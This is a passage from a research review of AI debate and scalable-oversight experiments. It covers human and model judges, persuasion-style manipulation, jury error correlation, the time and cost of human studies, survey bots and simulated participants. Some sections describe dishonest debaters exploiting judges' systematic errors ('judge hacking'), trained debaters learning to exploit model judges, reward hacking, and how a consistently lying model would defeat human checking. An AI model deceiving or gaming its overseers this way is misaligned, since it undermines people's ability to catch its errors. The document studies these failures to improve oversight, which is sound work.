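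The appendix lists each model's verdict on each debate but does not compare the models' shifts with people's. Liu and colleagues preregistered that comparison but left it out because they judged it less central to the paper. The listed verdicts allow a rough comparison. The models chose the culprit in 150 of 192 verdicts when the culprit's accuser used a persuasive style, and in 53 of 192 when the opponent did. Half of that gap is about 25 percentage points, three times the human shift. This does not show that people are three times harder to manipulate, because the researchers kept only debates that had swayed at least one model, which biases the comparison against the models.

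If the researchers had stopped after the screening, they would have found a larger effect and had no way to tell that it was the wrong size for people. The judges' mistakes, which most experiments would treat as noise to reduce, are part of what the researchers want to measure here, because a developer who trains debaters on human verdicts will also train them on those mistakes. One reader chose a culprit partly because they sympathized with the other suspect's reserved manner, an error that a more accurate simulated judge would not have made.

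### When judges already know the model's answer

Consultancy and debate experiments usually hide which answer the AI system really favours. In practice, people who check a model's work often know its answer and believe it is usually right. Recchia and colleagues tested judges in that position.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They gave an answer and a probability, talked to GPT-3.5, and then answered again. Participants knew the model was right most of the time, and the researchers chose questions so that its direct answer was right on three of the four. Half the participants first read an argument for each answer, which amounts to a one-turn debate.

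Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model's direct answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by accepting all of them. Participants who read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, and the planned test found no significant benefit from the arguments. The arguments did seem to help on questions the model got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that analysis. Participants gave the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions where the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of those conversations, the model had switched to the correct answer by itself, so in more than a quarter of the apparent successes the participant had not detected the error. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning. This is real oversight, but much of it would fail if the model lied consistently.

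In the second experiment, which gave people better conditions, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list GPT-4 wrote of things to look up to help check its answer. The group with the list scored 73%, the group without it scored 74%, and GPT-4's own answers were again right 75% of the time. Ten other people who researched the questions without any AI help also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106.

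After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, including when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people found support for one of the answer's claims and counted it in favour of the conclusion. Confirmation bias is a natural explanation, but the available web pages may also mislead everybody on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, in which case an unbiased researcher would move towards the same wrong answers. Testing which explanation is right would take a large group that researches the same questions without seeing the model's answer, and ten people are too few.

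Either way, the experiment casts doubt on the common assumption that more time and better tools will let a person overseeing a model catch its errors. Recchia and colleagues are especially concerned about people who have to decide whether a powerful model is aligned. Those people will probably have seen the model be right about nearly everything else.

### Systematic errors and juries

A judge's random errors are less dangerous than errors a debater can predict. In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that dishonest debaters could win through judge hacking, which means exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of arguing for the truth. Carro and colleagues describe the argument as theoretical and report its proposed remedy of replacing the single judge with a diverse jury.

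Most experiments report a judge's average accuracy, which can be high even when the judge makes errors that a skilled debater could exploit. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of questions. If the questions come up at random, 1% of verdicts are wrong. But in a recursive debate, where the debaters break a large question into smaller ones, a dishonest debater may be able to choose which small question the judge has to settle. If 100 are available and the judge has an independent 1% chance of error on each, the chance that the judge is wrong about at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

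A jury helps if its members make different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small language models as judges, gives a formula that applies equally to people. If each of *K* jurors errs with probability *ε*, and the errors of any two jurors have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the jury's error is

(1/*K*) · *ε*(1 − *ε*) · [1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*]

If jurors' errors are independent (*ρ* = 0), seven jurors cut the variance to a seventh of a single juror's. At *ρ* = 0.5, they cut it only to four sevenths, and no jury of any size gets it below half. In *SLMJury*, the best jury of three models was right only slightly more often than the best single model (89.61% vs. 89.55%), because the top models shared most of their mistakes.

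By Condorcet's theorem, adding jurors makes the majority less likely to be right on cases that most people get wrong. Among the readers in the detective study who explained their verdicts, 72% solved the quarterback story but only 29% solved a story about a missing briefcase. If seven such readers voted independently, the majority would be right about 90% of the time on the first story and about 11% of the time on the second. Diverse jurors might avoid this problem, but nobody has yet shown how to choose jurors whose errors differ where a debater would try to exploit them.

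Carro and colleagues tested juries of human judges. With a weighted vote, jury accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, a gain of about 19 points, compared with about 16 for single judges. Their five human experiments averaged around 100 participants, too few to establish a three-point difference. The results therefore show that human juries can work, but not that they are more accurate than single judges. The debaters were also not trying to exploit errors that the jurors shared.

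The Alignment Project suggests giving more weight to raters who are more confident, but the evidence for this conflicts. Carro and colleagues found that judges who were very confident after a debate were more often right. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the most confident readers were right less than half the time, and each additional point of confidence on a seven-point scale raised the odds of favoring the manipulated side by 19%, although that result was barely significant. Weighting by confidence would not have improved accuracy there and might have strengthened the manipulation. Developers would need to check how confidence relates to accuracy on their own task before weighting raters this way.

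### Lay judges and untrained debaters

The judges in these experiments were mostly members of the public who spent minutes on each question. Professionals might do better, but Liu and colleagues cite research that found anchoring among trained courtroom judges. In their own study, neither experience judging debates nor familiarity with the bias being tested protected readers from it. Recchia and colleagues selected their freelancers for commitment and still saw the same deference to the model. Neither study included the people most likely to oversee advanced AI systems, such as a laboratory's own researchers, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to them.

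The more serious limit is that nobody trained these debaters against human judges. Liu and colleagues told their models which styles to use, and Carro and colleagues ran an existing model without further training. A debater trained on thousands of human verdicts might find tactics that researchers wouldn't think to test. Honest debaters would also learn, and might become good at exposing those tactics. Experiments with untrained debaters don't show which side would gain more, so they give neither an upper nor a lower bound on how well people would judge trained ones.

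Measurements from experiments with human judges stay useful for a limited time. Verdicts on one generation of debaters show how people respond to that generation's arguments. Once training changes the arguments, researchers need new verdicts from people who haven't learned the answers in an earlier round.

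## Time and cost of studies with people

If every new generation of debaters needs new verdicts, researchers will have to run the same kind of study for each one. Each study goes through design, ethics review, preregistration (publicly recording the hypotheses and analysis plan in advance), recruitment and screening, sessions, exclusions and analysis. AI agents can greatly shorten some of these steps but barely affect others.

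### The steps of a study

Models already do much of the work of designing studies with people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to filter fact-checked claims about COVID-19 by six criteria, such as whether a false version would sound plausible, and then chose 121 claims by hand. GPT-4o then matched claims to the survey questions each participant had answered. Liu and colleagues had a model score their detective debates against a judging rubric before any person read them.

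The ethics review board at Liu's university decided that the detective study did not count as human subjects research, so it needed no formal review. Rahman and colleagues had to get full approval before they started. Neither paper reports how long the review took, and neither do the two longer trials discussed below, so the two weeks assumed earlier for approval and recruitment remain a guess. Agents can draft an application in minutes, but they can't make a committee meet sooner. A laboratory might avoid most of the wait by getting approval once for a protocol that it reuses with each new set of debates.

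Preregistration does not have to delay a study. In the longer of the two trials, the researchers registered the study before it began and filed the detailed statistical plan while participants were working.

Recruitment from an online panel can be quick, but researchers have reasons to slow it down. Liu and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants. They had planned to open the study to 20 people and then to the other 380, but they instead used four stages over 14 days, which gave them more chances to catch problems in the data. Each participant needed 15 minutes and none depended on another's answers, so the 14 days don't show how fast Prolific could have supplied all 400. Agents could check each batch as soon as it came in, so some of the 14 days probably went to research labour that agents can speed up.

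Excluding participants and analyzing data can mostly be automated too. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute or couldn't say what the story was about, and software can apply both rules instantly. Two of the researchers also sorted 242 written explanations by the kind of reasoning used, agreed on 80%, and met to settle the rest. Rahman and colleagues reviewed all 650 of their screening surveys by hand.

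### What lay participants cost

In their detective study, Liu and colleagues paid each participant $4.50 for an expected 15 minutes, or $18 an hour. For 400 people, that comes to 100 hours and $1,800. Participants also got $0.50 for naming the culprit, which could add at most $200. The preregistered bonus was $1, but the researchers halved it to save money. Prolific charged Rahman and colleagues a fee equal to a third of what participants earned, and at that rate the detective study would have cost about $2,500.

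The study's evidence on individual persuasive styles is weak, but more participants could have largely fixed this. Testing each of the four styles separately would have taken about 1,060 readers, by the estimate in the previous section. Their base pay would have been about $4,800, which any AI company could have afforded.

Screening takes more time and money when researchers need a particular kind of person. Rahman and colleagues wanted equal numbers of judges with mainstream and skeptical views on COVID-19. They paid 650 of the 39,736 eligible people on Prolific to complete a survey, which took a median of 9.5 minutes, then shortlisted 158 and chose 68. The survey cost $1,973 including fees, or about $29 per chosen judge. It took about 103 hours of participants' time, compared with 164 hours for the 896 debate and consultancy sessions that the researchers kept, which averaged about 11 minutes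 each. At the survey's rate of roughly $16 an hour, those sessions would have cost about $2,600 before fees.

Reusing judges saves screening costs but can weaken a comparison between methods. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancy sessions first, then invited 51 of the 68 judges back for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully. The debate judges were therefore more carefully selected and more practised than the consultancy judges. Recruiting two separate groups would have avoided this and let the consultancy and debate sessions run at the same time, for perhaps another $2,000 of screening.

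Longer tasks cost more. The freelancers in the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues spent nearly 1,700 hours on their questions in all, which would cost about $30,000 at $18 an hour. Training a model on human verdicts could cost much more than either kind of experiment. Ten million one-minute judgments, a number within the range that Irving and Askell could not rule out, would cost $3 million at the same rate.

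Paying participants is a minor obstacle in experiments with members of the public. Most of the delay comes from getting approval, screening participants, releasing the study cautiously in batches, and running phases one after another.

### Expert participants

Domain experts cost more per hour, but a higher wage alone would not make a short study expensive. At an assumed $200 an hour, the 100 hours in the detective study would cost $20,000.

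Finding experts is harder. About one in ten of the people Rahman and colleagues surveyed became a judge, and each survey cost about $3. If only one in 500 people had the required expertise, finding 68 judges the same way would require about $100,000 to survey 34,000 people, nearly as many as the 39,736 who were eligible for the original study. Researchers would instead recruit through professional networks or a panel that already records members' occupations, and would then have to schedule sessions around the experts' other work.

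A shortage of qualified participants also limits how many studies can run in parallel. An online panel can supply separate groups of lay judges for several debate experiments at once. If only a few hundred people in the world can judge whether a proof or an interpretability result is sound, experiments that need them will have to draw on the same people. Many of them will be alignment researchers, so each hour they spend as participants takes time from their research, in addition to the fee.

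### Effects that take weeks

Some studies are slow because the effect they measure takes time to appear. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a joint project of MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether different kinds of chatbot conversation make people lonelier or more dependent on the chatbot. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, by text or in one of two voice styles, and surveyed them weekly.

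The researchers enrolled 2,539 people, and 981 completed the study. Reasons for exclusion included missing the daily task three days in a row and taking more than 72 hours to return a weekly survey. Each person who finished earned $100, so these payments totaled about $98,000. The heavy dropout also makes the results harder to interpret, since people who keep up a daily task for a month may differ from those who stop.

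Neither faster agents nor more participants can shorten the 28 days. Studying ten times as many people for a tenth of the time would give the same number of person-days, but no information about the fourth week. Fang and colleagues think even 28 days may be too short to capture longer-term effects. They also had no control group that went without a chatbot, so they could not separate the chatbot's overall effect on loneliness from seasonal changes such as holidays. Adding one would fix this problem without making the trial longer.

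Researchers might use an early measurement to predict a later effect, but they would first need a long trial to show that the prediction works. In the chatbot study, loneliness at the start strongly predicted loneliness at the end. This shows only that lonely people tend to stay lonely, not that an early measurement can predict which version of the chatbot makes loneliness worse.

A trial of laboratory skills took twice as long, running from June 26 to August 22, 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help untrained people with laboratory work that could be misused to make viruses. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and chatbots. Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 four-hour sessions. Part of the work was growing human cells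 through three rounds of culture, and the cells need time to multiply no matter how quickly anyone plans the next step.

| Study | People | Time per person | Total hours | Length of data collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 400 | 15 minutes | 100 | 14 days |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 2.5 hours of chatting | 2,400 | 28 days |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | 148 hours | 22,600 | 58 days |

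At $18 an hour, participants' time in the biology trial would cost about $400,000, before any spending on the laboratory or staff.

Correcting a planning error in such a trial takes another full trial. Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% (five people) and 5.2% (four people). With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual approximation for a one-sided test, an 80% chance would require about 320 people per group, roughly four times as many as took part. Because the two groups already used separate rooms and worked in morning and afternoon shifts, researchers would need several more laboratories, or about four trials in a row lasting nearly eight months in total.

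The intermediate results favored the chatbot group. More of the chatbot group completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and they succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Researchers who relied on progress through the steps would have reported a benefit that the final outcome did not confirm, though too few participants achieved the final outcome to rule out a benefit.

Hong and colleagues published the results of the biology trial on February 18, 2026, almost 26 weeks after it ended. The sessions took about a quarter of the 34 weeks from first session to publication. If agents had done everything after the trial ten times faster, the results would have come out in about 11 weeks. Even if agents had done that work instantly, the sessions would have limited the speed-up to about fourfold. Agents may also have been unable to shorten some of those 26 weeks, because an advisory board assessed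 the risks of publishing and had to authorise it.

### Results about models that have been replaced

Models change faster than these trials can finish. According to an Epoch AI count reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, models led the Epoch Capabilities Index for a median of about seven weeks, and the lead had changed 17 times since February 2024. The biology trial's sessions alone ran longer than that median, and the time from first session to publication was nearly five times as long as the median. During the trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. Participants in the chatbot group got access to both, so the result reflects a changing mixture of models.

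A result can stay valid for longer than seven weeks, because a new leader may be only slightly better than the old one. How quickly it becomes outdated depends on what the researchers wanted to know. A finding that people become overconfident after reading one side of an argument is mainly about people, so it may hold for years. The biology trial measured how much particular chatbots could help novices, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

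Researchers could start a new group every two weeks and give each group the latest models. After the first group finished, they would get a result every two weeks. But each result would still describe models from at least eight weeks earlier, and the overlapping groups would need about four times the laboratory space.

### AI-written answers in participant panels

Online participants are cheap partly because nobody watches them work, but this also makes it hard to tell whether they did the work themselves. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI program that answers surveys without human help. In an abstract reproduced in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), he argues that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response came from a person. His experiment shows what such a program can do but does not measure how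 many are already taking surveys.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood and later authors overstate the danger and treat several distinct risks as one. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply after 12 weeks. A separate study, covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, concluded that chatbots are not yet infiltrating survey data, and an outside researcher called it rigorous. Prolific employs one of the reply's authors and two of the study's, and former advisers to the company worked on both. These ties are a reason for caution, particularly because Liu's and Rahman's groups both recruited through Prolific. Still, contamination could be rare so far even though Westwood and later authors have shown that it is possible.

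Human fraud may be the larger problem for now. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global trade in which people exchange tips on getting into surveys and sell worker accounts. Many answers that look automated come from people who speak little English. Real participants can also hand part of the task to a language model. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) examines participants who do this for open-ended questions. Rahman and colleagues required at least 50 characters of written feedback in each of three rounds, and a tired participant could easily have a chatbot write it.

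Participants who pass their task to a language model harm research on human judgment more than ordinary noise does, because they bias the result. In the detective study, persuasive styles moved the six screening models by about 25 percentage points and people by 8.6. If one reader in ten had passed the debate to a model that reacted like those six, a true human shift of 8.6 points would have appeared as about 10.2. Recruiting more readers from the same source would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias. The contamination would also make people look more like language models, so researchers testing simulated participants against this data would overestimate how closely the simulations match people.

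Liu and colleagues used checks meant to catch careless people. Each speech stayed on screen for a minimum time before the reader could continue, but a program can wait that long. In-person supervision is stricter but does not fully prevent AI use. Hong and colleagues gave participants locked-down laptops and blocked chatbots on the laboratory network, yet four of the 76 people in the internet group later reported occasional use of AI tools.

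The time and money needed for stronger verification depend mainly on how much live contact it requires. A five-minute video call with each of Liu's 400 participants would add $600 in participant payments at the same rate and about 33 hours of staff time. The calls would also require appointments, whereas participants in the original study could start whenever they liked. Because the study was so cheap, scheduling could be a bigger obstacle than the added expense.

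## Simulated judges compared with human judges

A model judge that replaces a human supervisor needs high accuracy, measured as the share of its verdicts that match the known answer. If the model is instead used to predict how people would judge, it needs fidelity, which means matching their verdicts closely, including their mistakes. A laboratory might use such predictions to choose between two debate protocols before paying anyone to test them.

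A model's accuracy is a poor measure of how closely it matches human judges. Suppose people judge 70% of true-or-false claims correctly and a model judges 80% of the same claims correctly. They could agree on as few as 50% or as many as 90%. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. Someone who only wants to rank two protocols can accept a looser match, because a model that is ten points more accurate than people under both protocols still ranks them in the same order.

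### Early work with model judges

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues had people and weaker models judge answers to questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Debate helped both kinds of judge, and human judges reached up to 88% accuracy, according to Rahman and colleagues.

In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested model judges on mathematics, code, logic and problems with images, where the judge could often see all the evidence. As a baseline, the judge also answered each question without a debate. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the results, debate offered little benefit over this baseline when nothing was hidden from the judge. It could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them. Kenton,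 Siegel and colleagues suggested that judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task for models fine-tuned to answer questions directly. If so, some failures of model judges come from their training, and there is no reason to expect the same failures in people.

### Judges with assigned personas

Rahman and colleagues had people judge COVID-19 claims in 448 debate and 448 consultancy sessions. Judges gave a verdict, questioned the AI advisers over three rounds, and then gave a second verdict.

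| Judges' views on COVID-19 | Debate: accuracy before → after | Consultancy: accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both for judges with mainstream views and for skeptical judges. Consultancy made the mainstream judges less accurate and the skeptical ones more accurate, so accuracy after debate was 15 points higher than after consultancy for mainstream judges and 5 points higher for skeptical ones. The paper describes debate's benefit as greatest for mainstream judges because of this difference, but a test of whether the two groups responded differently was inconclusive (*p* = 0.13). The 7-point gain within the debate sessions is safer evidence than the overall 10-point gap between debate and consultancy, because the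 researchers picked the debate judges from among the consultancy judges.

Many of the losses in consultancy came from judges who started with the right answer and then faced a consultant arguing for the wrong one. They kept the right answer in only 49% of 140 such sessions. Consultancy also made people's confidence less informative, worsening their Brier score from 0.266 to 0.335, while debate improved it from 0.272 to 0.231. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

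The researchers then gave GPT-4o personas copied from the real participants. Each persona listed traits such as age, education, religion and politics, along with yes-or-no answers to thirteen questions about COVID-19. After debate, GPT-4o with a persona was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters also had the persona and 77.3% when they did not. GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%, and a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 70.7%.

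The personas scored 78.5%, about 8 points higher than the 70.1% scored by the people they were modeled on. That is a good result for supervision but a poor one for predicting human accuracy, because the error is larger than the entire gain that people got from debate. GPT-4o without a persona came within 0.3 points of the human figure.

Model judges could match human judges on average and still give different verdicts on individual claims. Rahman and colleagues reran each claim with model judges and reported how often the model's verdict matched the person's. This agreement rate includes shared mistakes as well as shared correct answers. Because each claim has only two possible verdicts, the share of claims that both judged wrongly can be calculated, at least roughly, as half of (agreement + human error rate + model error rate − 1).

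| After debate | GPT-4o without persona | GPT-4o with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.8% | 78.5% |
| Agreement with the human judge | 67.9% | 66.1% |
| Agreement expected if mistakes were unrelated | 58% | 61% |
| Share of people's mistakes that the model also made | 47% | 29% |

The last two rows depend on the assumption that the accuracy and agreement figures describe the same sessions. If they do, the persona made the model more accurate but less likely to agree with the person it was simulating. Among skeptical judges, whose views the persona was supposed to supply, agreement fell from 70.4% to 64.8%.

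Some or all of the accuracy gain may have come from stricter instructions about evidence rather than from the persona itself. The persona prompt for debates included instructions to challenge claims made without a proper citation and to count evidence as verified only if it came with a source link. The default prompt had looser instructions about evidence. Testing the default judge with the stricter instructions would show how much of the gain they explain, and that experiment needs no human participants.

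In consultancy, personas raised simulated judges' agreement with human judges from 52.2%, which is near chance, to 64.7%. Agreement between 60% and 70% is hard to evaluate without knowing how often two people agree on the same claim. Even perfect copies of the participants would not reach 100%, because judges asked their own questions and could therefore read different arguments.

All five types of judge did better with debate than with consultancy, so a laboratory using only model judges would have chosen the right protocol. It would have got the size of the effect wrong, however, because Qwen2.5-7B did 19 points better with debate and people only 10. Rahman and colleagues extended the work to climate claims using only model judges, so concluding that debate also helps people judge those claims requires assuming that models and people would again rank the protocols the same way.

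### People and models on unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues give a reason to doubt that assumption. They conclude that debate helps human judges but gives mixed results when the judges are models weaker than the debaters.

Ninety-two people each read a debate about a pair of statements they had already judged, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = .028 after correction for multiple tests). Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched from right to wrong. Among 80 people in consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. Based on the reported counts, the change in accuracy was about 19 points more favorable in debate than in consultancy, with a 95% interval from roughly 2 to 36.

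The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, which probably exaggerates the gain. People who guess badly once will tend to score closer to 50% when they guess again, even if they have learned nothing. Two other groups, of 127 and 105 people, read the same kind of debate before a group discussion. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in the first and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the second. Across all 324 people, it rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This is still good evidence that debate helped, but the gain is about 10 points rather than the headline 16.

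The models were correct far more often than people before the debate. The table shows how many initially wrong judges the debate corrected and how many initially correct judges it misled, for people and for the five proprietary models with no assigned belief.

| Judge | Accuracy before → after | Initially wrong, then corrected | Initially right, then misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (three groups) | 48.5% → 58.6% | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
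| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 was statistically significant (*p* = .044), though the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was close (*p* = .068). But four of the five models corrected their mistakes about as often as people did, or more often, and all five abandoned correct answers less often. People gained more because they had many more mistakes to correct. If people had started at 85% and changed their minds at the rates in the table, their accuracy would have fallen to about 77%. A judge who started with the same accuracy as people but changed answers at GPT-5.2's rates would have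 gained about 22 points.

These projections are rough. The questions a model gets wrong are probably harder than those an uninformed person gets wrong, and people who knew more would presumably abandon fewer correct answers. No domain experts checked the statements, so some of the models' apparent mistakes could be errors in the answer key. An error in the key distorts the results much more for a judge who is right 90% of the time than for one who is close to guessing.

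Carro and colleagues recognise that the models probably knew the facts from training and had little room to improve. They therefore also assigned each model judge a general belief about the topic, true in half the runs and false in the rest, which lowered initial accuracy to 50–54%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 9.9 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 7.1, both statistically significant, and changed the accuracy of the other three by no more than about 1.5 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain was almost the same as that of the 324 people.

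An assigned belief also differs from a real one. Models' initial answers on specific statements matched their assigned general belief 87% of the time, while people's answers matched their own general belief 67% of the time. Each model was instructed to answer authentically from its assigned perspective but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a model that kept the false answer may have been following the first instruction. The debaters had to argue consistently from one general belief or the other, which may have made it easier for the judge to tell which statement suited its role.

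That could explain why GPT-5.2, which benefited most from debate when it had no assigned belief, fell from 16.7% to 5.6% when told to hold a false one. The 45 people in the first debate group who actually held the false belief went from 20.0% to 44.4%, although that change was not significant after correction, so telling a model to hold a false belief doesn't seem to simulate a person who holds it well.

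The three small open models give the conclusion more support. Their accuracy without assigned beliefs was between 68% and 74%, which left room to improve, but all three became less accurate with assigned beliefs. Only Gemma-3-4B's decline, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was significant. Much of the lost accuracy came from speaking order. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. A debater trained against such a judge could win by going first and would learn little about persuading anyone else.

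After debate, people became more confident, and the most confident were more often right, but proprietary models with assigned beliefs all became less confident, even those whose accuracy improved. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with an assigned false belief were less confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. A method that weights human votes by confidence could therefore look harmful in a trial with these simulated judges.

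The proprietary models without assigned beliefs did better than people as supervisors in every case. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate, but it was still right 78.9% of the time afterward, 20 points above the human figure. The models' advantage comes largely from facts they already knew, and such knowledge would not help on questions where the debaters know more than any available judge. The study's doubts about automated supervision are reasonable for those questions, but its evidence comes mostly from easier ones.

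### Groups of judges

Carro and colleagues formed their human juries only after the experiment, by sorting 216 people who had already given their verdicts into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. These juries gained about 19 points with confidence-weighted voting. The same people gained 13 points individually, so voting added about 6. Weighting the votes by confidence made very little difference, since 47 groups reached the right answer with weights and 45 without.

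After the debate, the accuracy of groups of three model judges rose from 52.5% to 55.3% with weighted voting and from 50.5% to 53.8% with equal votes, but neither gain was significant. All three judges in each group were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and two of them were always instructed to hold the same belief. When that belief was false, an equal vote was right 12% of the time both before and after the debate. In human groups where most members held the false belief, accuracy rose from 19% to 42%. The comparison is therefore between groups of different people and groups of nearly identical judges. A fairer test would take votes from different models, which the study did not try.

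After discussing a debate, mixed panels of seven models became more accurate, rising from 58.3% to 64.3%, whereas panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so it is unclear whether the variety of models or of personas helped. Discussion didn't improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their confidence kept rising. A laboratory that used mixed model panels to decide whether human judges should discuss debates would have expected a benefit that the human groups didn't show.

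### Debate as a source of rewards

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests whether debate improves the rewards that a model judge would give on programming and logic problems with known answers. A strong model proposes a solution and argues for it. The same model, acting as a critic, then agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model labels the solution correct or incorrect. The comparison condition has no critic.

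The study scores judges by macro-F1, the average of their F1 scores for the labels "correct" and "incorrect". For each label, F1 is 2*TP*/(2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP* is the number of times the judge applied the label correctly, *FP* the number of times it applied the label wrongly, and *FN* the number of times it failed to apply the label when it should have. A judge that calls every solution correct could have high accuracy if most solutions are right, but its F1 for "incorrect" would be zero.

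| Strong model / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the first three pairs, the critic cut judges' approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points. This matters for training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to repeat the error. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

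In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked solutions much less often once a critic had spoken, and treated its opinion as evidence. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, a limitation stated in the paper, but the pattern suggests measuring before training whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies what the critic says, which would take little effort.

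The first condition would often hold for a human judge on difficult code. The second is less certain, because participants in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues readily deferred to a model they believed was usually right. Testing whether people check the critic's claims or simply accept them would require having them read the same solutions and criticisms.

Other researchers have since trained debaters with model judges. Carro and colleagues report that Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning by training against a weaker model, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. They credit Kenton, Janzer and colleagues with the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback. In reward hacking, a model earns high rewards by exploiting flaws in how its work is scored. This reduction is a success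 for automation because the rewards came from a model and training did not have to wait for human verdicts.

The study doesn't show how the trained debaters would affect people. Training against a model judge favours arguments that persuade that judge. Some may exploit weaknesses that people lack, such as Llama's preference for the first speaker. Others may also persuade people, and a developer who measured only the model judge's mistakes couldn't tell which arguments were which. A fall in the model's error rate also wouldn't show that people had become harder to mislead.

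A direct test would show people debates from before and after training and compare how often each set misleads them. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in human accuracy from 60% to 50%, the test would need about 390 readers for each set. At the $4.50 per reader that Liu and colleagues paid, the base pay for both sets would be about $3,500. A developer could run millions of training debates with a model judge and repeat the human test only at intervals.

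## Validation studies of simulated participants

A developer that tests its debaters on people only periodically has to rely on simulated judges in between. Too few debate experiments have been done to show whether simulated judges are reliable, but social scientists have spent several years comparing simulated participants with real ones on voting, personality, shopping, economic games and attitudes to technology.

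### How researchers make and test simulated participants

The simplest method is a demographic prompt, which gives a language model a few facts about a person, such as age, race and political party, and asks how that person would answer. A more detailed prompt includes what the person said in an interview, or their answers to hundreds of other questions. Researchers often call a model prompted this way a digital twin. A third method fine-tunes the model on records of what people did in earlier studies.

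A simulation can succeed in one respect and fail in another. Suppose half of a group answers 2 on a seven-point scale, the other half answers 6, and a persuasive message moves everyone up by half a point. A model that answers 4 for every person before the message and 6 after it gets the starting average and the direction of the effect right. But it makes the effect four times too large, shows no spread, and starts two points off for every individual. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) therefore sorts studies that support simulated participants by whether their strongest check against people covered only averages, whole distributions, or individuals.

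### Group averages

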